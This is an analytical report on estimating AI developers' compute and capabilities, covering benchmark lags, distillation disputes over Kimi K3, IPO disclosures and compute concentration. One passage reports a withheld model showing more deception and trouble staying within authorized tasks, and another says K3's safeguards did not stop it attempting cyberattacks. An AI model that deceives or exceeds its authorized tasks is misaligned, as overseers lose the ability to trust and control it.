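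Some model releases include enough detail to check the developer's claims about compute. In testimony to the House science committee, the policy researcher Allen cites DeepSeek's statement that it trained its V3 model in 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, which have the H100's peak speed but slower connections between chips. At peak speed, those chips could have done 2.0 × 10²⁵ operations in that time. Epoch AI estimates that V3 needed 3.3 × 10²⁴, or 17% of that, which is a believable rate for a large cluster. A rate of 60% would have suggested that DeepSeek was hiding chip-hours. The chip-hour total can't be used to work out the size of the cluster, since 2,000 chips could do the work in 58 days and 20,000 in six. It also covers only the final training run, which Cunningham thinks may account for a fifth or less of the compute needed to develop a model.

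Small details can identify the chips. Meituan said it had trained LongCat on more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators with less memory than an H800, which has 80 gigabytes. Cunningham notes that this rules out Huawei's 910C, which has 128 gigabytes, and fits its older 910B, which has 64. Moonshot AI mentions in the footnotes to its launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), that it ran some of its tests on Nvidia's H20, the slower chip made for China.

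### Scores on a common scale

Developers choose which test results to announce, so their announcements are hard to compare. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. Epoch AI infers the difficulty of each benchmark from the pattern of results and gives more weight to those that are most informative. The scale itself is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Since September 2024 the best score has risen by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI, whose data of September 1, 2026, give these results:

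| Developer | Highest-scoring model | ECI | 90% interval | When the frontier passed this score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 | – |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 | June 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 154.7–159.7 | March 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 155.2–159.6 | March 2026 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 154.6–158.3 | March 2026 |
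| SpaceXAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 154.5–158.3 | February 2026 |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro (August) | 155.2 | 153.5–157.2 | February 2026 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 153.4–157.8 | February 2026 |
| Mistral AI (France) | Mistral Medium 3.5 | 142.5 | 139.7–145.3 | December 2024 |

The order of the six developers from Moonshot to Meta is uncertain because their intervals overlap so much. The table also ranks releases rather than developers. Google DeepMind's entry is from its faster, cheaper Flash line, and the company had far more compute than Moonshot.

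Epoch AI reported in June that open-weight models, regardless of country, lagged the frontier by an average of four months between January 1 and May 28, 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and looked for the last date on which the frontier was not significantly better. If the open-weight model had to score higher outright, the average lag would be six months. Epoch AI separately reports that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

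Epoch AI has not listed a newer average lag for general capability, but the September scores allow an update. Kimi K3 came out on July 16 with a score that the frontier had passed on March 5, so it was 4.4 months behind. At 14 points a year, its 5.2-point deficit gives the same lag. The Axios headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) was therefore premature, though K3 did beat every American model in one ranking of front-end coding. The lag had grown to 5.9 months by September 1, with no better open-weight model in the data. A lag measured on the day of a big release is usually smaller than the average.

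This also helps explain why official estimates seem to disagree. CAISI (2026), the American government's testing center, put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April. On the ECI it was 8.5 months behind, while Kimi K2.6, released the same week, was 5.0 months behind. The two models' scores differ by less than two points, but the frontier had hardly moved for three months in 2025, so that small difference became a gap of 3.5 months.

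The lag also varies by skill. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that open-weight models trailed closed models by four to seven months on narrow cybersecurity tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity in October 2026, and about seven months in understanding furniture assembly from photographs.

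Whether a follower is catching up with the leader can depend on the measure. Suppose the leader answers 99% of questions correctly and the follower 90%, and two years later they answer 99.9% and 99%. The gap has shrunk from nine points to 0.9, but the follower still makes ten times as many mistakes. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) prove that on any score with a maximum, a developer with a fixed budget eventually catches up with one whose spending grows exponentially, because both gain from better chips and methods. On a score that rises with the logarithm of compute, the gap keeps growing. Most benchmarks are of the first kind, while the ECI seems closer to the second. The first kind matters more to someone who needs a fixed task done reliably, but in a contest between attackers and defenders, a permanent lead on the second kind could be decisive.

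### Models that developers keep back

Reuters reported on September 28, 2026, that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had already trained. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A list of releases made in October would therefore have left out a model that OpenAI had and could still use.

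Even a successful model is usually in use before the public gets it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for the earlier model, says the model had already helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. OpenAI gave some organizations access first, then everyone else over the following days. An early version of Kimi K3 did most of Moonshot's work on kernels, the low-level code that runs on the chips. Google DeepMind published its "AI co-mathematician" in May 2026, but Epoch AI's data still list it as unreleased.

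Customers may also get a weaker version of a model than the developer has. When UK AISI and CAISI tested American closed models for hacking ability, they switched off the safeguards that make the public versions refuse. The developers can presumably do the same.

The size of the gap is mostly guesswork, but the growth rate gives a starting point:

Hidden lead ≈ 14 points × months between finishing a model and releasing it ÷ 12

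On the day it releases a model, a developer that keeps pace with the frontier and takes three months to release each model would have an internal one about 3.5 points better. That is two-thirds of the gap between Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5. Release lags are also misleading if some developers wait longer than others to release their models. If Anthropic waited three months and Moonshot only one, K3's true lag would be 6.4 months instead of 4.4.

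An unusually long pause between releases could mean that a developer has failed to improve its model, found a safety problem, run short of chips to serve customers, or decided to keep the model for its own research. OpenAI's main releases between December 2025 and July 2026 came 4 to 11 weeks apart, so a 10-week pause means very little. A six-month pause would be more informative, especially if the company kept adding chips and its researchers kept announcing results that its public models couldn't reproduce.

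Progress across the whole frontier can also appear to pause. The best ECI score did not change from June 9 to September 1, 2026, and ended 2.7 points below the trend, though still within the range that Epoch AI expected. GPT-6 Astra, which is missing from those data, scores 98% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark, where the best models had scored close to 90% in July, so at least some of the apparent slowdown was a delay in releasing or scoring better models.

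### Distillation

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The weaker model learns from worked answers it might otherwise have needed a lot of trial and error to find, so its developer can approach a rival's capability with less compute. The method is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

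On September 8, 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. The White House had used the same phrase in April, according to DW. Anthropic had separately accused Alibaba's Qwen laboratory of using 25,000 fake accounts to copy Claude. Beijing had rejected the earlier accusations as baseless and called American threats of sanctions "technological bullying". During talks in July, Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique.

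The disagreement is mostly about how much distillation helps. Reuters reported in November that one American official considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Giulia Neaher, an analyst at the Stimson Center, told DW that talent, infrastructure and resources had contributed a great deal to Kimi's progress.

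The amount of copied text is probably small. If each of 25,000 accounts had collected a million tokens (an invented figure), the total would be 25 billion, less than 0.1% of the text that LongCat trained on. Distilled answers could still matter a lot in the later stages of training, where quality counts for more than quantity. They can't replace the initial training run, so a developer that uses distillation needs less compute but still needs a large cluster.

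### Kimi K3 and the question of chips

A week after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the White House science director, Michael Kratsios, accused the company of acquiring servers with Nvidia's banned GB300 chips, using more of them in Thailand, and distilling Claude Fable 5. He published no evidence, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3*. A Chinese embassy spokesperson called the accusations "completely baseless", according to Thairath Online. An American official had earlier said that DeepSeek trained a model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, but would not say how the government knew, according to ARY News' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*.

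According to The Next Web's summary, Bloomberg's sources gave a different account of K3, saying Moonshot had trained it on 20,000 H200 chips from Alibaba's cloud. Alibaba denied supplying H200s but did not deny the 20,000-chip arrangement. A person familiar with Moonshot also confirmed that the company could get Blackwells through Southeast Asia, but did not say whether it rented or bought them. Renting them was generally legal at the time, but buying them was not.

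The compute estimate shows whether the smaller cluster would have been enough. If Moonshot achieved the same 17% of peak speed as DeepSeek:

2.2 × 10²⁵ ÷ (20,000 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.17 × 86,400 seconds a day) = 38 days

With five times as much compute for experiments and later training, the whole program would have taken a little over six months. A model this strong was therefore possible without any Blackwells, so its release is about equally likely under either account. The type of chip matters more, because if Alibaba had supplied H20s, which have about 15% of the H200's 8-bit speed, the final run alone would have taken more than eight months.

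Several explanations could be true at once:

| Explanation | Evidence so far | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper chips from Alibaba's cloud | Bloomberg's sources, and Alibaba's partial denial | Alibaba's bills, or chip-hours from Moonshot |
| Blackwells in Southeast Asia | Kratsios's post, and a source who confirms access | Customer logs and chip serial numbers from operators in Thailand |
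| A more efficient design | Moonshot claims 2.5 times K2's efficiency | Tests by others who train small models with the published design |
| Distillation of Claude | Kratsios's post, and uneven skills | Anthropic's account logs, compared with the dates of K3's training |
| Tuning to public benchmarks | Weak results on some difficult tests | Scores on private tests |

K3's skills are uneven. The Decoder reports that it scored only about 39% on FrontierMath's hardest tier despite leading in front-end coding. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test on 41 flaws in the software that runs web code in Chrome. K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so in 20 cases on average. The Decoder considers this unevenness consistent with distillation, since a model trained on another's outputs might learn only the skills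 those outputs show. But a developer that concentrated on programming would get a similar result, so the pattern is only weak evidence of distillation.

The dates limit how much Fable 5 can have contributed. Anthropic released it on June 9, 37 days before K3. Moonshot must have started a 38-day final run before that release, so unless it had earlier access, it could have used Fable 5's answers only in the last stages. It could have copied older Claude models for longer. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi calls the model "somewhat distilled" and judges its later training closer to the frontier than its initial training, which fits late copying.

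Efficient design and an ordinary Hopper cluster seem sufficient to explain most of K3's performance, and distillation probably helped. Moonshot could still have used banned chips. Tom's Hardware relays a report that Moonshot trained K3 on Blackwells, and a company with access to faster chips would have had good reason to use them.

### After the weights are public

Moonshot published K3's weights in late July, when demand had already exceeded its computing capacity and new subscribers were on a waiting list. Other companies then began selling access to K3 on their own chips. The release let K3 reach users Moonshot couldn't serve itself, but Moonshot gave up the power to decide who those users were.

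By releasing K3's weights, Moonshot also gave up the power to decide how the model behaves. In *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3*, Feng and Bertoncini (2026) describe how their company, Applied Compute, retrained K3 as a programming agent and now sells tools for customers to do the same. UK AISI and CAISI found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks even before the weights were out. If Moonshot strengthened the safeguards in a later version, anyone could keep using the old one. American sanctions could make it harder for Moonshot to raise money, but they couldn't remove the copies people already have.

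K3 is too large to run on a home computer, so control doesn't pass to everybody. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators, which would cost $1.6–2.0 million at Hopper prices and need about 93 kilowatts of IT power. A medium-sized company could afford them, and the building wouldn't stand out in satellite images. A government that wanted to know who was running K3 would have to find thousands of possible sites of this size.

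A strong open release can be evidence that a developer is able to build more than previously estimated, and that the capability is less concentrated. After an open release, Moonshot still has its staff, its chips and whatever it is training next. It controls access to that next model until it publishes the weights, and a developer can stop publishing weights, as Meta has with its recent models.

### Applying the five tests

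A model release is direct evidence of the developer's capability and of its decision to publish. The developer still controls access to a closed model after release. The name on an open-weight release identifies who made the model but gives very little indication of who uses it now.

The ECI's intervals for leading models mostly extend two or three points either side, which is about two months of progress. The choice between Epoch AI's two rules for catching up adds another two months of uncertainty. Estimates of training compute are accurate to within perhaps 10% when a developer discloses both active parameters and tokens, but can easily be wrong by a factor of two or more when it doesn't.

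A model's scores usually appear within weeks of its release, so most of the delay after training comes before the release. In that time the developer has to test the model, add safeguards and find chips to serve it. Outsiders rarely learn when training ended.

A strong release is good evidence that a developer is capable, but the absence of one is poor evidence that it isn't. High scores on private tests are hard to fake, especially with open weights, which anyone can examine. Tuning a model to public benchmarks is much easier, and Epoch AI cites some evidence that open-weight developers do more of it. Hiding capability is easier still, since a developer only has to withhold its models.

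Benchmark scores don't depend on Nvidia's accounts or on estimates of power use, so they provide a check on the chip counts. Many of the stories about how Moonshot built K3 repeat one post by Kratsios or one Bloomberg report, so there are fewer independent sources than stories. Distillation can also link two developers' scores. If K3 was trained on Claude's outputs, part of its score reflects Anthropic's work.

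## Checking estimates against compulsory disclosures

Outsiders can rarely check their estimates of AI companies. Amazon's count of its Trainium2 chips cut one estimate almost in half, but Amazon chose when to publish it. In 2026 SpaceX and Anthropic had to disclose much more because they were selling shares to the public, and their prospectuses are among the best available tests of earlier estimates.

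### SpaceX's chips and power

SpaceX reports that its two Colossus data centers had a combined "compute power" of about 1.0 GW as of March 31, 2026. Epoch AI uses this and other company statements to count the chips. Colossus 1 has 200,000 Hoppers and 30,000 Blackwells, and Colossus 2 had two groups of 110,000 Blackwells by April. Together they amount to about 832,000 H100 equivalents.

The chips and the power figure can be checked against each other. At Epoch AI's usual power per chip, Colossus 1 needs 353 MW of IT power and Colossus 2 needs 474 MW. The total, 827 MW, is 17% below SpaceX's figure. The two would match if SpaceX meant facility power with an overhead factor of 1.21, which is plausible, but the prospectus doesn't make clear whether it did.

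Three outside figures for Colossus 2 can be compared with the result:

| Outside figure | Estimate | Based on SpaceX's disclosures | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's November 2025 forecast of facility power in February 2026 | 1,000 MW | about 660 MW by April | about 50% too high |
| Compute implied by the March 2026 turbine permit | 1.04 million H100e | 556,000 H100e | 87% too high |
| An investor's assumption about chips in mid-2026 | 550,000 | 220,000 | 150% too high |

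The first two errors came mostly from timing. The permit-based figure was 87% too high in the spring and about 30% too low by late November, because Colossus 2 kept growing. The third error, from Robonomics' *SpaceX*, was avoidable. Elon Musk had announced 550,000 chips for Colossus 2 in 2025, and the investor seems to have mistaken this plan for an actual count. That many Blackwells would need at least 1,150 MW, more than SpaceX reported for both sites.

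Epoch AI's later estimates of SpaceX's compute rely partly on the prospectus, so it can't be used to check them. The prospectus also doesn't give capacity for the end of 2025, so it doesn't confirm Epoch AI's finding, based on satellite images, that only the first 110,000 chips were in place at Colossus 2 that January.

Compulsory disclosures can still include promotional claims. For example, SpaceX calls itself "the first company to deploy a coherent gigawatt-scale AI training cluster". Judging by the chip counts, neither site was close to a gigawatt of IT power in March, so the claim seems to depend on counting both sites as one cluster.

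Companies also have some choice over what they leave out of their filings. According to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing*, an earlier draft gave a cost of $2.7 million per megawatt for the first two groups of chips at Colossus 2. That figure can't have included the chips themselves, because a megawatt powers about 478 GB200s, which would cost $13 million even at the price of older Hoppers. Morningstar's conclusion that SpaceX could recover its spending on AI infrastructure in under a month is therefore almost certainly wrong.

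Voting power can be read directly from disclosures. SpaceX's *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026) states that Musk held 84.3% of the votes before the listing and was expected to hold about 83.6% afterward. Germany's financial regulator approved the prospectus for completeness, clarity and consistency, but did not verify its chip or share counts.

### Anthropic's commitments

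Anthropic published its prospectus on October 26. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) lists minimum payments of $110.0 billion to Amazon through April 2036, about $114.5 billion to Google through July 2033 and $44.9 billion to Microsoft through May 2033. A week later Anthropic raised the Google figure to $121.3 billion, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). Anthropic owes these minimums whether or not it uses the capacity, and it can end any of the three agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches it and doesn't fix the breach.

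Before the filing, analysts had to rely on announcements and leaks. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* used Anthropic's announcements to count more than $180 billion of commitments. The prospectus put the total at $542–567 billion, according to Forlini.

| Quantity | Earlier figure | Prospectus | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute cost, second quarter of 2026 | About $6 billion, from press reports of Anthropic's plans | $5.6 billion | 7% too high |
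| Commitment to Amazon | About $100 billion, from press reports | $110.0 billion | 9% too low |
| Commitment to Microsoft | $30 billion, announced in November 2025 | $44.9 billion | 33% too low |
| All compute commitments | Over $180 billion, from announcements | $542–567 billion | About two-thirds too low |

The leaked spending plan was a better guide to Anthropic's future capacity than the public announcements. Anthropic may have signed some of the missing deals later, but an analyst who added up press releases would still have badly underestimated how much it had secured.

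Even with the prospectus, readers disagree about the total of Anthropic's commitments. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reported $750 billion from a leaked draft, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts it at roughly $800 billion. Adding Anthropic's deals with SpaceX and the rent for its own data centers to Forlini's total would give about $790–810 billion, though that may count some of them twice. Zinner cautions against adding these figures to find what Anthropic must pay, because some are minimums, either side can cancel others, and others depend on future deliveries. Anthropic also left the totals blank in its own table of commitments.

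The spending figures help with an older dispute. OpenAI's memo gave Anthropic 1.4 GW at the end of 2025, whereas the companies' reported cloud bills suggested about 0.8 GW. Zinner reports that compute and infrastructure took 55% of Anthropic's $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026, or about $9.0 billion. Subtracting $5.6 billion for the second quarter leaves about $3.4 billion for the first. The implied price depends on how much compute Anthropic had:

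| Capacity at the end of 2025 | Compute | Price paid in early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 GW | 1.19 million H100e | about $1.30 per H100e-hour |
| 0.8 GW | 690,000 H100e | about $2.25 per H100e-hour |

Large customers with long contracts were paying $1.30–1.60 in August 2025, so the memo's figure fits the accounts much better. It may be slightly high, because Anthropic was also adding chips during the quarter, which would lower the implied price further.

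The prospectus also suggests that SpaceX's June description of its lease to Anthropic is out of date. The two companies signed more deals through October, and Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month from December, two and a half times the original rent. The earliest exit dates are now around April and June 2027. At $3.00–4.50 per H100e-hour, the new rent would pay for 0.9–1.4 million H100e. Even if Colossus 2 grows to the 1.8 million H100e that Epoch AI forecasts for early 2027, Anthropic would be using more than half of the SpaceX capacity not leased to Google.

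According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's founders hold a special Class F share that will let them largely run the company, and together with employees they can overrule the trust that outsiders had often said would choose most of its directors. The trust takes over once enough founders leave. Amazon and Google face ownership caps of 12% and 14.99%, but Zinner notes that each can waive its own cap. Amazon has also promised up to $15 billion more in financing, which it releases in stages as Anthropic meets computing capacity targets under their commercial agreements. This may give Amazon more influence over where Anthropic runs its models than its shares do.

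### Unnamed customers

American accounting rules require a listed company to disclose when one customer provides at least 10% of its revenue, but not to name the customer. In the quarter ending July 2025, Nvidia reported that two direct customers had provided 23% and 16% of its $46.7 billion in revenue, or about $10.7 billion and $7.5 billion. A reader can infer that no other direct customer spent more than about $4.7 billion. But the two may be server assemblers, so the percentages are weak evidence of who owns the chips. "Customer A" may also refer to different companies in different filings.

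Nvidia's sentence about an "AI research and deployment company" is more useful because it concerns a user that buys through cloud providers. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold over 13 million H100e by the end of 2025. If the company is OpenAI, its 1.74 million would be up to 13% of that. This fits Nvidia's description of a "meaningful amount" of revenue, but the test is weak because a share half that size would also fit.

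A deal's visibility depends on the size of the seller. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* points out that Anthropic's largest purchases appear in Google's and Amazon's filings only as part of larger totals. SpaceX described a smaller deal in detail because $15 billion a year was a large sum for the company. An analyst who looks only for named contracts will therefore tend to overstate a developer's dependence on smaller suppliers.

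### The survey of cryptocurrency miners

Governments can also collect data from companies that aren't selling shares. In January 2024 the Energy Information Administration, the US government's energy statistics agency, ordered cryptocurrency miners to report their electricity use. It had estimated that mining used between 0.6% and 2.3% of the country's electricity.

The EIA used an emergency procedure that let it skip the usual public comment period. The Texas Blockchain Council, an industry group, and the mining company Riot Platforms sued on February 22, and a federal judge temporarily blocked the survey the next day. On March 1 the EIA agreed to abandon it, destroy the answers it had received, and seek public comments before trying again. The miners had complained about revealing sensitive information, but the survey's weak point was the emergency procedure, and it might have survived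 if the EIA had taken the time for public comment first.

Through 2025 the EIA had no regular survey that separated data centers' electricity use from that of other commercial buildings. In 2026 it began pilot surveys of data centers in Texas, Washington state and northern Virginia, covering their power sources, consumption, servers and cooling. Even a good national survey would mainly help separate AI from other uses of power, and the public would probably see totals rather than each company's answers.

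### Reports that regulators keep

The European Union and California now require some AI developers to report on their models, but much of what they report stays with officials:

| Rule | What companies report | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training compute, training time and energy use of general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office, on request |
| EU energy efficiency rules | Annual energy data from data centers of 500 kW or more | Officials see each site, and the public sees totals |
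| California's SB 53 | Serious safety incidents, and summaries of catastrophic risks from using models internally | The state's Office of Emergency Services |

Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed, or will pass, 10²⁵ training operations. The Commission must publish a list of the models it classifies as posing systemic risk, most of which are above that threshold. The public therefore gets only a lower bound on compute. The estimates given earlier put Kimi K2 below the threshold and Kimi K3 above it. Developers must also publish a summary of their training data, which contains little information about who controls the model.

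SB 53 applies most of its duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with over 10²⁶ operations. Grok 4 would qualify by Epoch AI's estimate, but K3 would not. Developers that meet both thresholds must publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, but they don't have to disclose their chips or energy use. California could learn of an unreleased model like GPT-6.1 Astra from a developer's confidential summaries of internal risks, but outsiders would still have to rely on leaks.

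The United States briefly required something closer to a register of compute. Under President Biden's October 2023 order, companies had to report the location and capacity of any cluster above 10²⁰ operations per second, about 50,500 H100e. The pension fund's cluster, measured at 8-bit speed, would have been just below that threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished its detailed reporting rule. Federal officials can now learn about some foreign clusters from license applications under the November 2026 export rule, but export law generally keeps those applications confidential.

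### The argument over wider reporting

The main argument for wider compulsory reporting is that when disclosure is voluntary, companies tend to release information that supports what they want people to believe. A common rule would also make disclosure less of a disadvantage for each company, since its rivals would have to disclose too. At present, a developer that stays private can avoid the kind of test that SpaceX and Anthropic faced.

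Companies have good reasons to object to compulsory disclosure. A list of sites, chips and backup power could help a saboteur, and details of where model weights are stored could help a thief. A supplier could charge a developer more if it knew exactly how short of compute the developer was. Foreign rivals would also learn how quickly American companies were expanding, without publishing anything in return.

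The security objection is strong for network layouts and the location of weights, but weak for the total power of a campus visible in satellite images. The cost of disclosure is minor for a company with billions of dollars of chips, which it must already count for its accounts. Cost matters more for small data centers, so a threshold of perhaps 10 MW would make sense. Delaying publication could answer part of the commercial objection. If a developer quadruples its compute every year, a figure published six months late shows only half its current compute, but outsiders can still use it to check their earlier estimates.

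Reporting only to regulators would protect more secrets, but it would require everyone else to trust the regulator. It would also do little to correct the public estimates that investors, journalists and other governments use. No reporting rule would reveal a cluster whose owner is willing to lie about having it.

### Two disclosures that would help most

The most useful addition would be a count of the chips each frontier developer uses, by type and supplier, with the share used for research. This would replace the guesses about how Google and Meta divide their chips. Better figures for Nvidia's total sales would help less, because the known error in them is much smaller. Counting chips by type would also avoid the confusion between IT power and facility power that affects OpenAI's and SpaceX's figures.

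The second would be the exit terms of any contract that provides more than, say, 5% of a developer's compute: who can end it, from what date and with how much notice. Companies could withhold the price. SpaceX and Anthropic, which are competitors, have already published these terms for their lease without obvious harm to either. Anthropic's filing showed that a description a few months old was wrong about the size of the deal and the earliest date it could end.

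## Combining the indicators

Most questions about who controls AI need more than one indicator. To judge whether a developer could keep running a model after losing a supplier, for example, an analyst needs estimates of its chips, the terms of its contracts and some idea of who holds the weights. It is easy to mix up layers of control when combining these, or to count one source twice. A procedure based on Heuer's analysis of competing hypotheses reduces both risks:

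1. Choose one layer of control, such as owning chips or being able to withdraw them, and one date.
2. Write down at least two rival hypotheses.
3. List the evidence, including any searches that found nothing.
4. Mark the items that share a source, and give each group little more weight than a single item.
5. Combine the groups, using likelihood ratios for a yes-or-no question and ranges for a quantity.
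6. State a range, and name the observations that would change it most.

Choosing the layer before looking at the numbers matters, because otherwise an analyst can pick whichever layer supports the conclusion they wanted.

### How concentrated is AI compute?

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a handful of developers used most of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or whether many organizations did. Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which adds up the squares of all the market shares in percent:

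HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A monopoly has an index of 100² = 10,000, and ten equal companies have an index of 1,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same index. Under the 2023 merger guidelines of the US antitrust agencies, a market is highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800.

For the five developers that Epoch AI covers, the calculation is:

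| Developer | Million H100e, December 2025 | Share of the five | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.743 | 28.4% | 809 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.583 | 25.8% | 668 |
| Anthropic | 1.190 | 19.4% | 377 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.996 | 16.3% | 264 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.615 | 10.0% | 101 |
| Total | 6.127 | 100% | 2,219 |

An index of 2,219 is equivalent to about 4.5 developers with equal shares. It is well above the antitrust threshold, but that means very little here, because the decision to list five companies guarantees an index of at least 2,000, even if their shares are equal.

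The result is very different if the shares are calculated from all the AI compute that was running. With a world total of 16 million H100e, which assumes that chips take one quarter to install, the five developers contribute about 325 points. Other users would raise the index, to about 560 if the remaining compute belonged to 16 organizations as large as SpaceXAI. If installation took two quarters, the world total would be about 12 million H100e, and the five developers, with the same estimates, would contribute about 580 points.

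The index for owners needs a figure for each large company. Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) reports Epoch AI's estimates of just under 3.5 million H100e for Microsoft, 2.5 million for Amazon, 2.25 million for Meta and just over 1 million for Oracle. Together with Google's 5 million, these make up about 71% of the world total, the same share Epoch AI gives. With CoreWeave and xAI included, the index for owners is about 1,240, more than twice the index for users with a one-quarter delay.

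| What the index covers | HHI | Equivalent number of equal parties |
|---|---|---|
| Use, among five developers | 2,219 | 4.5 |
| Use, worldwide, if chips take one quarter to install | 325–560 | 18–31 |
| Ownership, among five hyperscalers | about 2,440 | 4.1 |
| Ownership, worldwide | about 1,240 | 8 |
| Ownership, by the owner's home country | over 6,000 | under 1.7 |
| Sales of AI chips, by value | at least 6,900 | under 1.5 |

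The row for home countries groups the hyperscalers, CoreWeave and xAI into one American bloc with 78% of the world's compute. This grouping is reasonable for judging which government has legal power over the owners, but very misleading for judging how many companies compete. The last row uses only Nvidia's 83% share of sales.

Worldwide, use was therefore much less concentrated than ownership. But the worldwide index for users understates how concentrated the ability to train the next frontier model was, because the owners of many of the other chips could not quickly have used them for a large training run. The index among the five is a better measure of that ability, though it leaves out Chinese developers such as Moonshot and DeepSeek.

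### Errors in the index and the ranking

Uncertainty about each developer's compute affects the index less than the choice of denominator does. If the errors in the five compute estimates are independent, the index among the five developers has a 90% interval of roughly 2,100–2,550. Across all values within the published intervals, the index ranges from 2,060 to 2,810.

It is much harder to say who was in the lead. One way to estimate the probability is to treat each developer's compute as lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. This suits quantities that could be wrong by some factor in either direction. A 90% interval covers 3.29 standard deviations of the bell curve, so for OpenAI:

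Standard deviation of the logarithm = ln(2.185 ÷ 1.251) ÷ 3.29 = 0.170

The same calculation gives 0.282 for Google DeepMind. If the two errors are independent, OpenAI's lead in standard deviations is:

ln(1.743 ÷ 1.583) ÷ √(0.170² + 0.282²) = 0.096 ÷ 0.329 = 0.29

That corresponds to a 61% chance that OpenAI had more compute. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, the chance would be about 65%. Epoch AI's central estimates for the end of 2024 instead put DeepMind ahead, with 420,000 H100e to OpenAI's 384,000.

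Better information about a few inputs could show whether OpenAI or DeepMind had more compute. One is the overhead of 1.14 for other IT equipment, which Epoch AI thinks could be from 1.00 to 1.35. If the true figure were 1.25, OpenAI's compute would be about 1.59 million H100e, almost the same as DeepMind's. But if Google had 20% less TPU compute than Epoch AI estimates, DeepMind's total would fall to 1.35 million and the chance that OpenAI led would rise to 78%. An error of that size is plausible, since Epoch AI has already revised its estimate of TPU compute by 36%.

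The estimates also go out of date quickly. If the world's stock of AI compute has kept growing 2.6-fold a year, the chips that existed in December 2025 make up about 40% of today's stock. If OpenAI and Anthropic quadruple their compute during 2026, as some analysts forecast, and the other three developers grow at the industry's rate, the five developers' contribution to the worldwide index would rise from 325 to about 560.

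### A suspected hidden cluster

An analyst may also need to determine whether a cluster exists at all. Suppose a company that resells servers in the United States can't account for chips with a combined capacity of 100,000 H100e, twice that of the pension fund's cluster. The analyst wants to know whether someone is running them together at an undisclosed site. The rival hypothesis is that no such cluster exists, because the chips are in warehouses, scattered among small customers or missing only from the paperwork.

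The analyst needs a starting probability that the cluster exists. Missing chips often have an ordinary explanation. For example, Nvidia at first couldn't find about 50,000 of Megaspeed's chips, then said it had located substantially all of them. A starting probability of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, seems reasonable, but another analyst could defend 5% or 50%.

The analyst then searches permits, satellite images and power filings, and finds nothing suspicious. The probabilities below are invented:

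| Search that finds nothing | Probability if the cluster exists | Probability if it doesn't | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permits | 40% | 95% | 0.42 |
| Satellite images | 25% | 90% | 0.28 |
| Power filings | 50% | 95% | 0.53 |
| All three, if independent | 5% | 81% | 0.06 |

The probabilities in the third column are below 100% because a search sometimes turns up a suspicious site that has nothing to do with AI. Images have the strongest effect because the cluster would need about 145 MW of IT power with H100s, or 83 MW with GB200s, and cooling equipment for that much heat is easy to see. Power data are less helpful because other customers use electricity in similar ways. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a government count of 137 American cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, or an average of 75 MW each, so a cluster of GB200s would look much like an ordinary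 mine in power data.

The analyst should search for the site, not just check whether it appears in a public database. Epoch AI's data center dataset covers only about 46% of the world's AI compute, so a real cluster could easily be missing from it. If a real cluster had a 54% chance of being missing, its absence would lower the analyst's estimate from 20% to only about 12%. The drop might be somewhat larger because the dataset concentrates on large sites.

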